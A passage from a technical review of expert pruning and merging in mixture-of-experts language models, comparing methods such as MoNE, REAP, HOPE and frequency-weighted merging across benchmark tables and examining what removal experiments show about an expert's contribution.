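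Zhang and colleagues found experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite that the router selected often but whose outputs varied little, and the same experts stood out on several tests. To choose which experts to replace, they multiply the variability of an expert's output by a term they call access frequency. The paper defines this term as the expert's mean gate weight when active, which doesn't depend on frequency. Ali and colleagues found that the released code instead averages the gate weight over all tokens, including those that don't use the expert. This average is $f_i m_i$ in the notation used earlier, so the rule as implemented does depend on frequency.

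The table shows average scores on nine multiple-choice tests, with 100 samples of general web text for calibration. The comparison method deletes the experts that the router uses least, without replacing them.

| Model | Intact | Least-used deleted, 25% | MoNE, 25% | Least-used deleted, 50% | MoNE, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 66.63 | 50.07 | 61.04 | 39.56 | 50.52 |
| Moonlight | 71.56 | 67.82 | 69.10 | 58.23 | 61.27 |
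| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.16 | 65.53 | 66.12 | 55.67 | 60.40 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 71.89 | 70.71 | 71.75 | 40.03 | 66.61 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.76 | 72.50 | 72.69 | 68.06 | 66.32 |

Replacing a quarter of the experts with MoNE lowered OLMoE's score by 5.6 points and the other models' scores by at most 2.5. MoNE beat usage-based deletion in nine of the ten comparisons, though often narrowly. The DeepSeek scores for deletion are doubtful because the paper reports identical results on all nine tests for two different calibration texts. With 1,000 samples and a quarter of the experts removed, usage-based deletion scored slightly higher than MoNE in DeepSeek (65.73 against 65.17).

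These results are weaker evidence about frequently used experts than the example of the constant output might suggest. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router sent only 6–9% of its traffic to the quarter of experts that MoNE replaced, compared with the 25% they would have received under even use, so MoNE mostly replaced experts that were little used. When MoNE replaced half of the experts, that half received 33–35% of the traffic, so some must have been in regular use, but deleting the least-used half instead gave a better score.

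### How much the constant contributes

MoNE differs from ordinary pruning in which experts it removes and what it replaces them with. To isolate the effect of the replacement, Ali and colleagues removed the same experts each time and changed only what replaced them. They compared MoNE's constant with rerouting to the next-ranked expert and with a linear function of the token's representation, fitted to imitate the missing expert.

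The result of rerouting depended on how the gate weights were set. Suppose a router gives four experts probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and selects two, and an engineer deletes the first expert. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the gate weights are the probabilities themselves, so the next two experts could keep their weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Many implementations instead recompute the probabilities without the deleted expert, which raises these weights to 0.5 and 0.33. The model was not trained with weights on that scale. Moonlight's router, by contrast, always rescales the weights of the experts it selects.

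The scores below are for models with half of their experts removed by MoNE's rule.

| Replacement for a removed expert | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Moonlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | 66.8 | 67.2 | 71.5 |
| Constant vector | 49.1 | 59.8 | 60.2 |
| Next-ranked expert, weights scaled as in training | 51.5 | 61.2 | 60.1 |
| Next-ranked expert, weights scaled the other way | 48.1 | 56.5 | 58.4 |
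| Fitted linear function | 52.5 | 60.3 | 61.6 |

When the gate weights were scaled correctly, rerouting tokens to another expert did better than replacing the removed expert with a constant in two models and about equally well in the third. The constant looked better only when the gate weights for rerouting were scaled incorrectly. MoNE's advantage over deleting experts by usage may therefore come more from its choice of experts, or from the comparison method's gate weights, than from the constants.

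Replacing experts with the linear function instead of the constant raised OLMoE's score by 3.45 points, so some of the variation in those experts' outputs that MoNE discards is useful to the model.

Multiple-choice tests also miss much of the damage. When Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts in their three models with constants, the models kept 92–97% of their multiple-choice accuracy but only 5–65% of their scores on GSM8K and 0–17% on programming. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, OLMoE's accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 52.77 to 3.34, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on the harder MATH problems fell from 50.48 to 9.44.

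Most of this loss came from calibrating on general text. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated the instruction-tuned versions on each task's training questions, OLMoE scored 67.48 on GSM8K, compared with 67.63 for the intact model, and Qwen3 scored 48.52 on MATH, compared with 46.94. Qwen2-57B was an exception, falling from 69.90 to 52.92 on GSM8K when calibrated on the task but only to 64.90 when calibrated on general text.

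An expert that is easy to imitate may still be important. Ali and colleagues chose which experts to remove from OLMoE by how closely the linear function reproduced their outputs. This changed only about 6% of the choices and left the average score about the same, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU by 2.6 to 4.3 points, almost to the level of guessing. The small part of those experts' output that the function did not reproduce evidently mattered for answering exam questions.

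## Pruning and merging experts in Switch-style models

Models built like the Switch Transformer run only one expert per token. Deleting that expert removes all of the layer's original output for the token, so the token must either go to another expert or skip the layer. OLMoE and Mixtral run several experts per token, so the others usually still contribute when one is deleted.

Take the earlier example of four experts with router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. A Switch-style router applies the softmax to all four scores and runs only expert 1, so the layer adds $0.64E_1$ to the residual stream. The effect of deleting expert 1 depends on what the software does with the token:

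| After the deletion | What the layer's output loses |
|---|---|
| The token skips the layer | $0.64E_1$ |
| Expert 2 runs with its original probability | $0.64E_1 - 0.24E_2$ |
| Expert 2 runs with a recomputed probability | $0.64E_1 - 0.67E_2$ |

If experts 1 and 2 compute the same output, the layer loses almost nothing in the last case. In one of the other two cases, it loses everything it added, and in the other, about 63%. So a redundant expert can look essential or expendable, depending on how the test handles its tokens.

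Usage counts are easier to interpret in Switch-style models because the router sends each token to exactly one expert. Deleting a set of experts therefore changes the layer's computation for a share of tokens equal to their combined frequency.

### Reducing a layer to one expert

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Specific Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, tested whether a model fine-tuned for a single task needs more than one expert per layer. They pre-trained a model with the Switch-Base architecture on books and English Wikipedia. Only two of its 12 layers had experts, with 32 in each. They then fine-tuned it separately for each task and dropped experts along the way:

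1. Divide the fine-tuning steps into 32 equal windows.
2. During each window, add up the gate weight that each expert receives.
3. At the end of the window, drop every expert whose share of the total is below $\beta/Z$, where $Z$ is the number of experts left and $\beta$ is a constant. With 20 experts left and $\beta = 0.5$, the cut-off is 2.5%.
4. Halfway through fine-tuning, keep only the highest-scoring expert in each layer and train it alone for the remaining steps.

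The models were tested on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test scored by word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | GLUE average | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 experts | 86.80 | 80.59 |
| One expert, alone from the halfway point | 86.16 | 80.40 |
| One expert, after dropping one per window until the end | 84.63 | 80.08 |
| Same architecture, never had experts | 85.32 | 79.77 |

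Chen and colleagues report that the single expert preserves 99.3% of the benefits, which is its average GLUE score divided by that of the 32-expert model. By that measure, the model that never had experts scores 98.3%. Having 32 experts added 1.48 points to the average, and the single expert kept 0.84 of them, or 57%. Almost two-thirds of what it kept came from CoLA, a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical. The average leaves out RTE because that test is small. With RTE included, the single expert keeps 35% of the gain.

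These scores are weak evidence about the original experts because the surviving expert kept learning. It trained alone for half of the fine-tuning and could learn what the dropped experts had contributed. Timing mattered too. Dropping one expert per window, which left the last one little time alone, lowered the GLUE average by 1.53 points, more than the whole benefit of having experts. The comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen expert with the same amount of training, so it can't show how much the selection rule mattered.

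On five tasks, Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the expert that the router selected most often. The resulting model beat the model without experts on only one task, by 0.17 points. Keeping the expert with the highest summed gate weight did better on all five. Counts and gate weights can favour different experts even when only one expert runs per token, because the gate weight still scales that expert's output.

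Pruning can also be based on how the router changes during fine-tuning, instead of how often each expert is used. *A Provably Effective Method for Pruning Experts in Fine-tuned Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) drops the experts whose router weights changed least in size during fine-tuning. The paper proves that this preserves accuracy in a simplified model with two classes and confirms the method on image classifiers.

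### Pruned models against smaller ones trained from scratch

*Revisiting SMoE Language Models by Evaluating Inefficiencies with Task Specific Expert Pruning*, an Amazon study by Sarkar, Lausen and colleagues, uses a more demanding comparison. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 8, 32, 64 or 128 experts in every other layer, routing each token to one expert. They then pruned the larger models to the size of the smaller ones by keeping the experts used most on each task's training text. They fine-tuned every model first on general instructions and then on the task. The scores are averages over six language-understanding tasks.

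| Experts per layer, before and after | Large model, intact | Large model, most-used experts kept | Small model, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 to 8 | 64.1 | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| 64 to 32 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| 128 to 64 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 64.9 |

The pruned models did worse than the small ones in all 18 individual comparisons. Keeping only the most-used experts therefore lost the whole advantage of training a larger model, even when the usage counts came from the right task and the model had time to recover. Sarkar and colleagues did not test random removal, so the result doesn't show whether another choice of experts would have done better.

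### Merging around the most-used experts

Li and colleagues merged experts instead of deleting them in switch-base-32, which has 32 experts in each of 12 layers. They fine-tuned the full model on a task and counted how often it used each expert on 256 training examples. These counts determined which experts became group centres and how many centres each layer had. To compare layers, they divided each expert's frequency by the highest in its layer, then kept the experts with the highest values across the model. Layers that used their experts evenly therefore kept more of them than layers dominated by a few. They kept an average of eight experts per layer, except in the first layer, which they left intact because merging it did much more damage.

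How unevenly the model used its experts depended on the layer and the task. On tasks that required choosing among given answers, such as labelling the sentiment of a film review, many experts in the layers that generate the output received no tokens. Use was less skewed when the model had to write an answer. Adapting the number of centres to this pattern, instead of using exactly eight in every layer, raised accuracy on COPA, a test of cause and effect, from 63% to 68%.

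Li and colleagues then assigned the other experts to these centres by router score and reordered their internal units, as described earlier. The reordering doesn't change what an expert computes. If $P$ reorders the units and $\sigma$ is the activation function,

$$W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x) = W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}\sigma(PW_{\text{in}}x),$$

so two experts can compute the same function with their units in different orders. Averaging them without reordering would mix unrelated units.

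Suppose a group has three experts, with usage frequencies of 12%, 3% and 1%. Dividing by their sum gives proportions of 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. If one aligned parameter has the values 0.8, 0 and −1.2 in the three experts, its merged value is

$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.1875 \times 0 + 0.0625 \times (-1.2) = 0.525.$$

An equal average would give −0.13. The router stays the same, but tokens it assigns to any of the three experts now go to the merged expert, which processes 16% of all tokens.

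Li and colleagues compared this method with deleting every expert except the centres, and with dropping experts gradually, as Chen and colleagues did. The three compressed models are the same size. SQuAD and HotpotQA are scored by exact match.

| Task | Full model | Merged | Others deleted | Gradual dropping | No experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.75 | 94.50 | 94.50 | 91.28 | 94.61 |
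| MRPC | 90.20 | 90.69 | 88.97 | 82.04 | 88.97 |
| MultiRC | 76.19 | 75.57 | 75.13 | 53.63 | 74.25 |
| COPA | 68.00 | 68.00 | 63.00 | 52.00 | 58.00 |
| WinoGrande | 61.80 | 61.80 | 61.64 | 58.56 | 58.72 |
| SQuAD | 65.39 | 65.66 | 64.80 | 54.40 | 63.65 |
| WikiQA | 96.45 | 96.34 | 96.27 | 95.24 | 96.12 |
| HotpotQA | 67.55 | 67.91 | 67.39 | 64.70 | 66.13 |

Merging averaged 77.6, nearly matching the full model's 77.7, while deletion averaged 76.5. More than half of the gap between merging and deletion comes from COPA, where merging's five-point lead amounts to five questions. On the other seven tasks, merging led by 0.5 points on average. On every task, gradual dropping did worse than a model with no experts, in contrast to Chen and colleagues' own results. Their model had experts in only two layers, so dropping experts removed less of the model.

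Here too, the results partly reflect retraining. After compression, Li and colleagues fine-tuned every model again and trained it to imitate the full model's outputs. Without the imitation training, the merged model scored 64 on COPA instead of 68.

Averaging experts does not by itself explain why merging outperforms deletion. Across four tasks, merging random groups of experts scored 72.9 on average, about the same as deletion (73.0), while merging groups based on router scores reached 75.0. Weighting the experts in those router-based groups equally, instead of by usage frequency, lowered the average to 73.4.

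Sarkar and colleagues also found that the grouping mattered. Their merging method, UNCURL, groups each layer's experts by the similarity of their router scores, and usage only determines each expert's weight within its group. It averaged 63.6, 64.3 and 65.0 in the three reductions above, slightly better than the small models trained from scratch. Larger reductions removed this benefit. Going from 128 experts to eight gave 60.8, below the 61.0 of a model without experts.

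Sarkar and colleagues took the eight most-used experts in each layer as centres for merging. On all three tasks they tried, the merged model did worse than one from which they had deleted the other 24 experts in each layer. Li and colleagues' rule, which lets the number of centres vary by layer, did much better on the same tasks. Usage seems to have been more helpful for deciding how many experts a layer needed than for choosing which experts to use when that number was fixed.

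### What a merge keeps of little-used experts

The merged expert retains part of the little-used experts, so a successful merge does not show that they were useless. In the three-expert example, leaving out the least-used expert would have made the parameter 0.64 instead of 0.525. Frequency weights may work well simply because the merged expert should resemble the expert whose tokens make up most of its input.

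A frequency-weighted merge does delete experts that received no tokens, because their share of the average is zero. If many experts were idle in the fine-tuned model and the merged model still performs well, this suggests that the task did not need them, though another task might.

Heavily used experts can also duplicate one another, and a ranking by frequency would then protect both copies.

Zhang and colleagues compared the outputs of Mixtral's experts on identical inputs and used the similarities to decide what to remove. They grouped each layer's experts so that similarity was high within groups and low between them, then reduced each group to one expert and averaged the corresponding rows of the router's matrix. They did not retrain the models, and the scores are averages over MMLU's four subject groups, BoolQ, OpenBookQA and RTE.

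| Method | 6 of 8 experts kept | 4 of 8 experts kept |
|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Most-used experts kept | 54.1 | 45.7 |
| Merging around the most-used experts | 57.8 | 29.1 |
| Reconstruction search | 59.9 | 50.8 |
| Similar experts grouped, equal average of each group | 62.3 | 54.3 |
| Similar experts grouped, most-used one of each kept | 62.6 | 53.7 |

Keeping only the most-used expert in each group worked about as well as averaging the group, so most of the gain came from the grouping. Zhang and colleagues got much worse results when they applied the same usage counts to the whole layer. Frequency can evidently help choose among similar experts, even where it fails to identify which kinds of expert the model needs.

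On Mixtral, Li and colleagues' merging method did no better than guessing when only four experts remained. That makes it seem more likely that their success on switch-base-32 depended on retraining, although Mixtral also differs in running two experts per token.

How similar a model's experts are depends partly on their initial weights. Zhang and colleagues pruned Qwen2-57B more successfully than DeepSeek-MoE-16B. They suggest that Qwen's experts are more alike because they started from the weights of an existing model, while DeepSeek's started from random values.

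### Why a merged expert cannot follow the router

When a router selects two experts together, it can change their proportions from token to token. Lasby and colleagues write the pair's contribution as

$$g_iE_i + g_jE_j = (g_i+g_j)\bigl[rE_i + (1-r)E_j\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{g_i}{g_i+g_j}.$$

A merged expert receives the combined weight $g_i+g_j$, but its own mixture is fixed. If it computes $\alpha E_i + (1-\alpha)E_j$ with a constant $\alpha$, the average squared error is

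$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g_i+g_j)^2\,(r-\alpha)^2\,\lVert E_i-E_j\rVert^2\bigr].$$

When the three factors are only weakly related across tokens, the best constant is the average of $r$, and the error is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g_i+g_j)^2\bigr]\cdot \mathrm{Var}(r)\cdot \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert E_i-E_j\rVert^2\bigr].$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.9 for half of the tokens and 0.2 for the others. The best constant is 0.55, and the variance of $r$ is 0.1225. If the combined gate weight is 0.5 and the experts' outputs are 10 apart, the squared error is $0.25 \times 0.1225 \times 100 \approx 3.1$, so the layer's output is wrong by about 1.75. The error is zero only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportions or the experts give the same output.

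The derivation assumes that averaging two experts' parameters averages their outputs, which is not true of real, nonlinear experts. Lasby and colleagues found that the weights of experts in the same group were much further apart than those of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, even after the experts were aligned. Averaging them can therefore produce a function unlike either original.

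A Switch-style router never selects two experts together, so it has no proportions to vary. The merged expert must still serve both sets of tokens. Let $p$ be the busier expert's share of the pair's tokens and $D$ the distance between the two outputs, and set the gate weights to 1. Under the same assumption about averaging, a frequency-weighted merge has an average squared error of

$$p(1-p)^2D^2 + (1-p)p^2D^2 = p(1-p)D^2.$$

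Deleting the rarer expert and sending its tokens to the busier one gives an average error of $(1-p)D^2$, where $p$ is the busier expert's share of the tokens. With a 90:10 split, merging lowers the average error only from $0.10D^2$ to $0.09D^2$. On the rarer expert's tokens, it lowers the error from $D^2$ to $0.81D^2$, so little of that expert's function survives. If the two experts are used equally, merging halves the average error. In theory, merging therefore has a small advantage over deletion in these models, which fits Li and colleagues' results.

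### Losses on written answers

Lasby and colleagues compared merging and pruning on models that run many small experts per token. The merging methods were Li and colleagues' rule and HC-SMoE, which groups experts by their average output over all calibration tokens, including those the router would send elsewhere. The scores below are for models with half their experts removed and no retraining. The calibration text came from the same domain for each kind of writing task and was programming text for the multiple-choice tests.

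| Model and method | Code | Creative writing | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B**, intact | 0.558 | 0.811 | 0.887 | 0.721 |
| Merging around the most-used experts | 0.397 | 0.725 | 0.831 | 0.451 |
| HC-SMoE merging | 0.364 | 0.008 | 0.728 | 0.542 |
| Deleting the least-used experts | 0.452 | 0.677 | 0.865 | 0.483 |
| REAP pruning | 0.541 | 0.718 | 0.857 | 0.503 |
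| **GLM-4.5-Air**, intact | 0.580 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.747 |
| Merging around the most-used experts | 0.284 | 0.391 | 0.465 | 0.444 |
| HC-SMoE merging | 0.419 | 0.593 | 0.700 | 0.564 |
| Deleting the least-used experts | 0.308 | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.521 |
| REAP pruning | 0.515 | 0.754 | 0.857 | 0.554 |

HC-SMoE had the best multiple-choice score for both models but did much worse than REAP on every writing task. Qwen3 merged with HC-SMoE almost completely lost the ability to write stories. Lasby and colleagues found that, as an answer grew longer, the merged models' predictions diverged from the original model's faster than the REAP-pruned model's did. The merged models' text was also more repetitive.

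Merging around the most-used experts did worse than deleting the least-used ones in seven of the eight comparisons. Both methods rely on usage, so averaging probably hurt performance here, although the merging method also varied the number of experts per layer.

HC-SMoE's performance depends partly on the calibration text. With general web text and a quarter of Qwen3's experts removed, it scored 0.641 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.709 for deleting the least-used experts. On code, HC-SMoE outperformed both pruning methods, scoring 0.449 with half of the experts removed, compared with 0.217 for REAP and zero for frequency pruning.

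That does not mean averaging preserved the coding experts, because HC-SMoE left many experts unmerged. It put the others into a few very large groups, one of which could contain just over half of a layer's experts. An expert with unusual outputs could therefore stay unmerged even if the router rarely chose it for web text. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the method may have succeeded mainly because of which experts it kept separate.

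### One expert per token in a recent model

Recent work rarely tests Switch-style routing. For example, in Ali and colleagues' comparison of replacements for deleted experts, each token still had eight experts in OLMoE and six in DeepSeek-V2-Lite after rerouting. *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) repeats the division between multiple-choice and written tasks. It adds that both pruning and merging usually require adjusting or retraining the router, but this is a general observation about mixture-of-experts models.

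Llama-4-Scout, one of the models that Lasby and colleagues tested, comes closest. Its router selects one of 16 experts for each token, and a shared expert also runs, so a token never loses all of its experts. These are the results without retraining:

| Method | Code, 25% removed | Code, 50% removed | Multiple choice, 25% removed | Multiple choice, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.738 |
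| Merging around the most-used experts | 0.511 | 0.430 | 0.699 | 0.649 |
| HC-SMoE merging | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.703 | 0.661 |
| Deleting the least-used experts | 0.508 | 0.449 | 0.711 | 0.661 |
| REAP pruning | 0.473 | 0.472 | 0.718 | 0.689 |

Merging around the most-used experts did about as well as deleting the others, or slightly worse, so the small theoretical advantage of merging did not appear. Each result comes from one calibration run, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could be chance. HC-SMoE's loss on code is much larger, probably because the averaged experts computed something different from the originals. The router's inability to vary the proportions of two merged experts can't explain this loss, because Llama-4-Scout never selects two routed experts together.

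## What a removal experiment can and cannot show about contribution

If a model gets worse without an expert, it seems safe to conclude that the expert was contributing something, and if nothing changes, that it wasn't. This inference depends on four assumptions:

1. Switching off an expert changes nothing else in the layer.
2. An expert contributes nothing if its removal has no effect.
3. The effects of removing experts one at a time add up to the effect of removing them together.
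4. A whole expert is the right unit to remove.

### What changes besides the expert

Researchers switch off an expert in one of three ways. They set its output to zero, they also rescale the remaining gate weights to make up for the gap, or they let the next-ranked expert run instead. Take the earlier example of four experts, where experts 1 and 2 have gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose that for one token these two experts both output the number 10, while expert 3 outputs −10. The intact layer then adds 10 to the residual stream. Switching off expert 1 gives three different results:

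| Method | Calculation | Layer adds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the output to zero | 0.27 × 10 | 2.7 | −7.3 |
| Rescale the remaining weight to 1 | 1 × 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Run the next-ranked expert | 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × (−10) | 4.6 | −5.4 |

Expert 1 looks essential in the first row and useless in the second. The result in the third row depends mostly on expert 3, because the change would have been zero if expert 3 had also output 10.

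Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, measured how much the removal method matters in real models. They used web text to find the half of each layer's experts with the lowest activation scores, then switched off that same half in different ways. Two of the methods run the next-ranked expert in place of a missing one. One recomputes the gate weights without the missing experts, and the other keeps the router's original probabilities. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 for four of their five instruction-tuned models.

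| Model | Intact | Output set to zero | Remaining weights rescaled | Next-ranked, weights recomputed | Next-ranked, original probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 10.9 | 799 | 16,073 | 233 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.0 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 45.2 | 16.6 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | 7.9 | 113 | 74.0 | 44.3 | 10,302 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 112 |

Removing the same experts raises DeepSeek's perplexity to 17 or to more than 250,000, depending on how the removal is done. On BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, the intact model scores 83.1. Without those experts, it scores 79.1 when the next-ranked experts are used at their original probabilities and 41.7 when the weights are rescaled.

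As in Ali and colleagues' tests of rerouting, the worst results come from gate weights on a scale that did not occur in training. Suppose the selected experts' weights in OLMoE add up to 0.4 and the missing experts held 0.1 of that. Rescaling the remaining 0.3 to 1 multiplies every surviving expert's output by 3.3, while the rest of the residual stream stays the same. In Granite and Qwen3, the weights normally add up to 1, so using the original probabilities makes the experts' outputs too small. In all five models, the method that didn't follow the model's training rule for scaling weights gave the highest perplexity.

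The wrong scale is harmful even when no expert is missing. Cheng and colleagues made OLMoE use 16 experts per token instead of eight, which left perplexity at 10.75. When they also rescaled the weights to add up to one, perplexity rose to 88.76.

The removal method can even affect whether a selection rule beats chance. When next-ranked experts filled the gaps in OLMoE, removing a random half of the experts gave perplexities of 86 to 106 in three trials, compared with 233 for removing the experts with low activation scores. With rescaled weights, random removal did worse, at 37,593 to 53,325 compared with 16,073. Models with perplexities this high can predict almost nothing, so the second comparison means little. The first is more informative, and it agrees with the results for removing a quarter of the experts, where random removal again did less harm (18.3 to 18.6, compared with 23.6). In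 Granite-3.1-3B, by contrast, the activation scores were far better than chance.

The router can be another source of damage because it was trained with all the experts present. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) retrained only the router of compressed models to imitate the original model's predictions. This consistently recovered a substantial part of the performance lost after pruning, merging and other changes to the experts. So some of the damage was avoidable without restoring any expert, although the retrained router may also have learned to find better substitutes.

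The total effect of removing an expert is enough for choosing a model to deploy, because the pruned model will run with one particular removal method. But a claim about the expert itself requires comparing methods. The best pair is setting the expert's output to zero and running the next-ranked expert instead, both with weights on the trained scale, because the difference between the results shows how much the replacement helps. Each result also needs its own baseline, in which the same number of randomly chosen experts are switched off in the same way.

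Even zeroing an expert's output is somewhat artificial. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally consider zeroing unprincipled unless zero is a component's default value. An expert does contribute zero to most tokens, but a layer that normally runs eight experts per token never runs seven during training.

### An expert with a duplicate

Suppose two experts compute the same thing, and either can replace the other. Removing either one alone leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both raises it by 1 nat. If we removed only one expert at a time, we would wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

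The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint effect among the members of a group. It averages each member's marginal effect over every order in which the members could be removed:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[C(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - C(B_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders, $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of experts removed before expert $i$, and $C$ is the cost of removing a set. There are only two orders for the duplicates. Whichever expert goes first costs 0 and the other costs 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The two values add up to the full cost of removing both.

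This divides credit more fairly, but it isn't always a better guide to pruning. For example, suppose the model also has a third expert that does something unrelated, and removing it always lowers performance by 0.4. The table shows which experts an engineer would delete using each score, with the resulting drop in performance in brackets.

| Number to delete | Best choice | Lowest single-removal cost | Lowest Shapley value |
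|---|---|---|---|
| One | Either duplicate (0) | Either duplicate (0) | The third expert (0.4) |
| Two | The third expert and one duplicate (0.4) | Both duplicates (1) | The third expert and one duplicate (0.4) |

Ranking these three experts by single removals gives the right choice for one deletion but the wrong choice for two. The opposite is true of ranking them by Shapley values. Any fixed ranking that gives the duplicates equal scores is wrong in at least one of these cases.

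Mueller uses an example from the philosophy of causation to describe the same problem. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing only one throw would not save the bottle, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related pattern, preemption, one cause keeps another from having any effect, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Earlier studies found preemption in language models, where some attention heads take over only when researchers switch off others.

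A mixture-of-experts router creates something like preemption in every layer. The next-ranked expert does not run on a token because other experts scored higher, and it would run only if one of them were removed. Removing the next-ranked expert while the others are present has no effect on that token, even if it would be a perfect substitute for one of them.

Overdetermination is harder to establish, and Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown it in large language models. When several components contribute to the same result, their effects often add up, so removing any one still has a measurable effect. The expert studies don't settle whether overdetermination occurs, because the small losses in OLMoE's early layers could reflect either redundancy or layers that contribute little.

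If removing a single expert reliably has no measured effect, that is enough to justify deleting it, however the credit should be divided among experts. To show that the expert contributes nothing, researchers would also have to remove it together with its likely substitutes, such as the experts with the most similar outputs or those the router ranks next. Mueller also recommends the reverse test, activating a component where it is normally inactive, as *Ban&Pick* did by forcing a model to use additional experts. If adding an expert produces an effect but removing it doesn't eliminate that effect, something else in the model was probably producing it too.

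### Removing several experts at once

Most pruning scores rate each expert separately and delete those with the lowest scores, which works best if the effects simply add up. Tseng and colleagues replace this assumption with a calculation for pairs. Write $a$ and $b$ for two experts' gate weight times output size, the quantity that REAP averages. If the router selects both for the same token and both are deleted, the squared size of what the layer loses can be as large as

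$$(a+b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab.$$

Scoring experts separately leaves out the last term. Suppose experts A and B each have a size of 1 and the router always selects them together, while expert C has a size of 1.2 and never runs with either. REAP would delete A and B, giving a squared loss of up to 4. Deleting A and C would give $1 + 1.44 = 2.44$, because they never run on the same token.

HOPE, Tseng and colleagues' method, records these products for every pair of experts in a layer and looks for the set of experts with the smallest total. In GLM-4.5-Air, the pair terms were on average 33% as large as the single-expert terms. Since deleting 64 experts involves 2,016 pairs, the pair terms can dominate the total.

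The practical gain is less clear. The table shows average scores for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on eight tests of mathematics, knowledge, programming and instruction following. The intact model scored 48.9.

| Calibration text | Experts removed | Frequency | REAP | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 25% | 43.9 | 48.7 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 40% | 36.1 | 43.2 | 46.9 |
| Programming | 50% | 32.2 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
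| Software repair | 25% | 30.4 | 47.1 | 47.3 |
| Software repair | 40% | 22.5 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
| Software repair | 50% | 20.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

HOPE has a large lead over REAP in only one row, and most of that lead comes from LiveCodeBench, where HOPE scored 62.4 and REAP 41.9. HOPE's advantage was more consistent on software repair by agents, where it beat REAP in every test at the highest pruning rates, by 2.8 points on average. Results for the larger Qwen3.5-122B are hard to interpret because the intact model scored only 26.7 on MMLU, close to guessing, and several pruned versions had higher averages than the intact model.

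HOPE also misses the duplicates described above if one runs only when the other has been removed. The router never selects the two together, so their pair term is zero and HOPE treats their removals as independent. It measures the loss from removing two experts that are active together, but not the loss from removing an expert's replacement as well.

OptEP, the method of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues that runs every expert during its search, can detect such duplicates. Write $y$ for the original output and $\tilde y$ for the output of the current mixture. An expert's score is large when its output $E$ lies in the direction that would reduce the remaining error, so for a single token it depends on the product

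$$(y - \tilde y)\cdot(E - \tilde y).$$

If the original output is 10, the mixture gives 4 and the expert outputs 10, the product is $(10 - 4) \times (10 - 4) = 36$. Once a duplicate has brought the mixture up to 10, the product is zero and the second copy adds nothing. This may be why OptEP outperformed REAP mainly at the smallest sizes, where losing both copies is most likely.

Shapley values take account of sets of every size, but a layer of 64 experts has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ subsets, too many to calculate the values exactly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective*, estimate them from a random sample. (This is a different group from Huang, Liao and colleagues, who compared ways of storing Mixtral's experts.) They sample a set more often if the router favours it, and stop each run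 of removals when so few experts remain that the results become unstable. Stopping early saves computation but could miss some redundancy, because if a run ends before the second of two duplicates is removed, neither appears to contribute anything.

When Huang and colleagues removed a quarter of Qwen2-57B's experts, perplexity rose by 0.92 and the model kept 96.4% of its average accuracy. They report that their method outperforms existing ones, but the 96.4% alone is not evidence of this, because Zhang, Han and colleagues kept 98.4% on a different set of tests by simply deleting the least-used quarter of the same model's experts.

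The effect of removing an expert may also depend on experts in other layers. Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* that tokens using a moderately popular expert in one layer may all go on to a rare expert in the next. Their method, MAESTRO, counts how often each expert follows each other expert as the model generates text, and turns the counts into the probabilities of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The last layer leads back to the first, for the next token. An expert's score is the long-run share of time the chain spends at that expert, and MAESTRO deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer.

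The next table shows the percentage of the intact model's performance that each method kept, averaged over five groups of tests. All the pruned models had brief additional training.

| Model | Experts removed | Random | REAP | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25% | 95.4 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50% | 83.9 | 89.4 | 92.6 |
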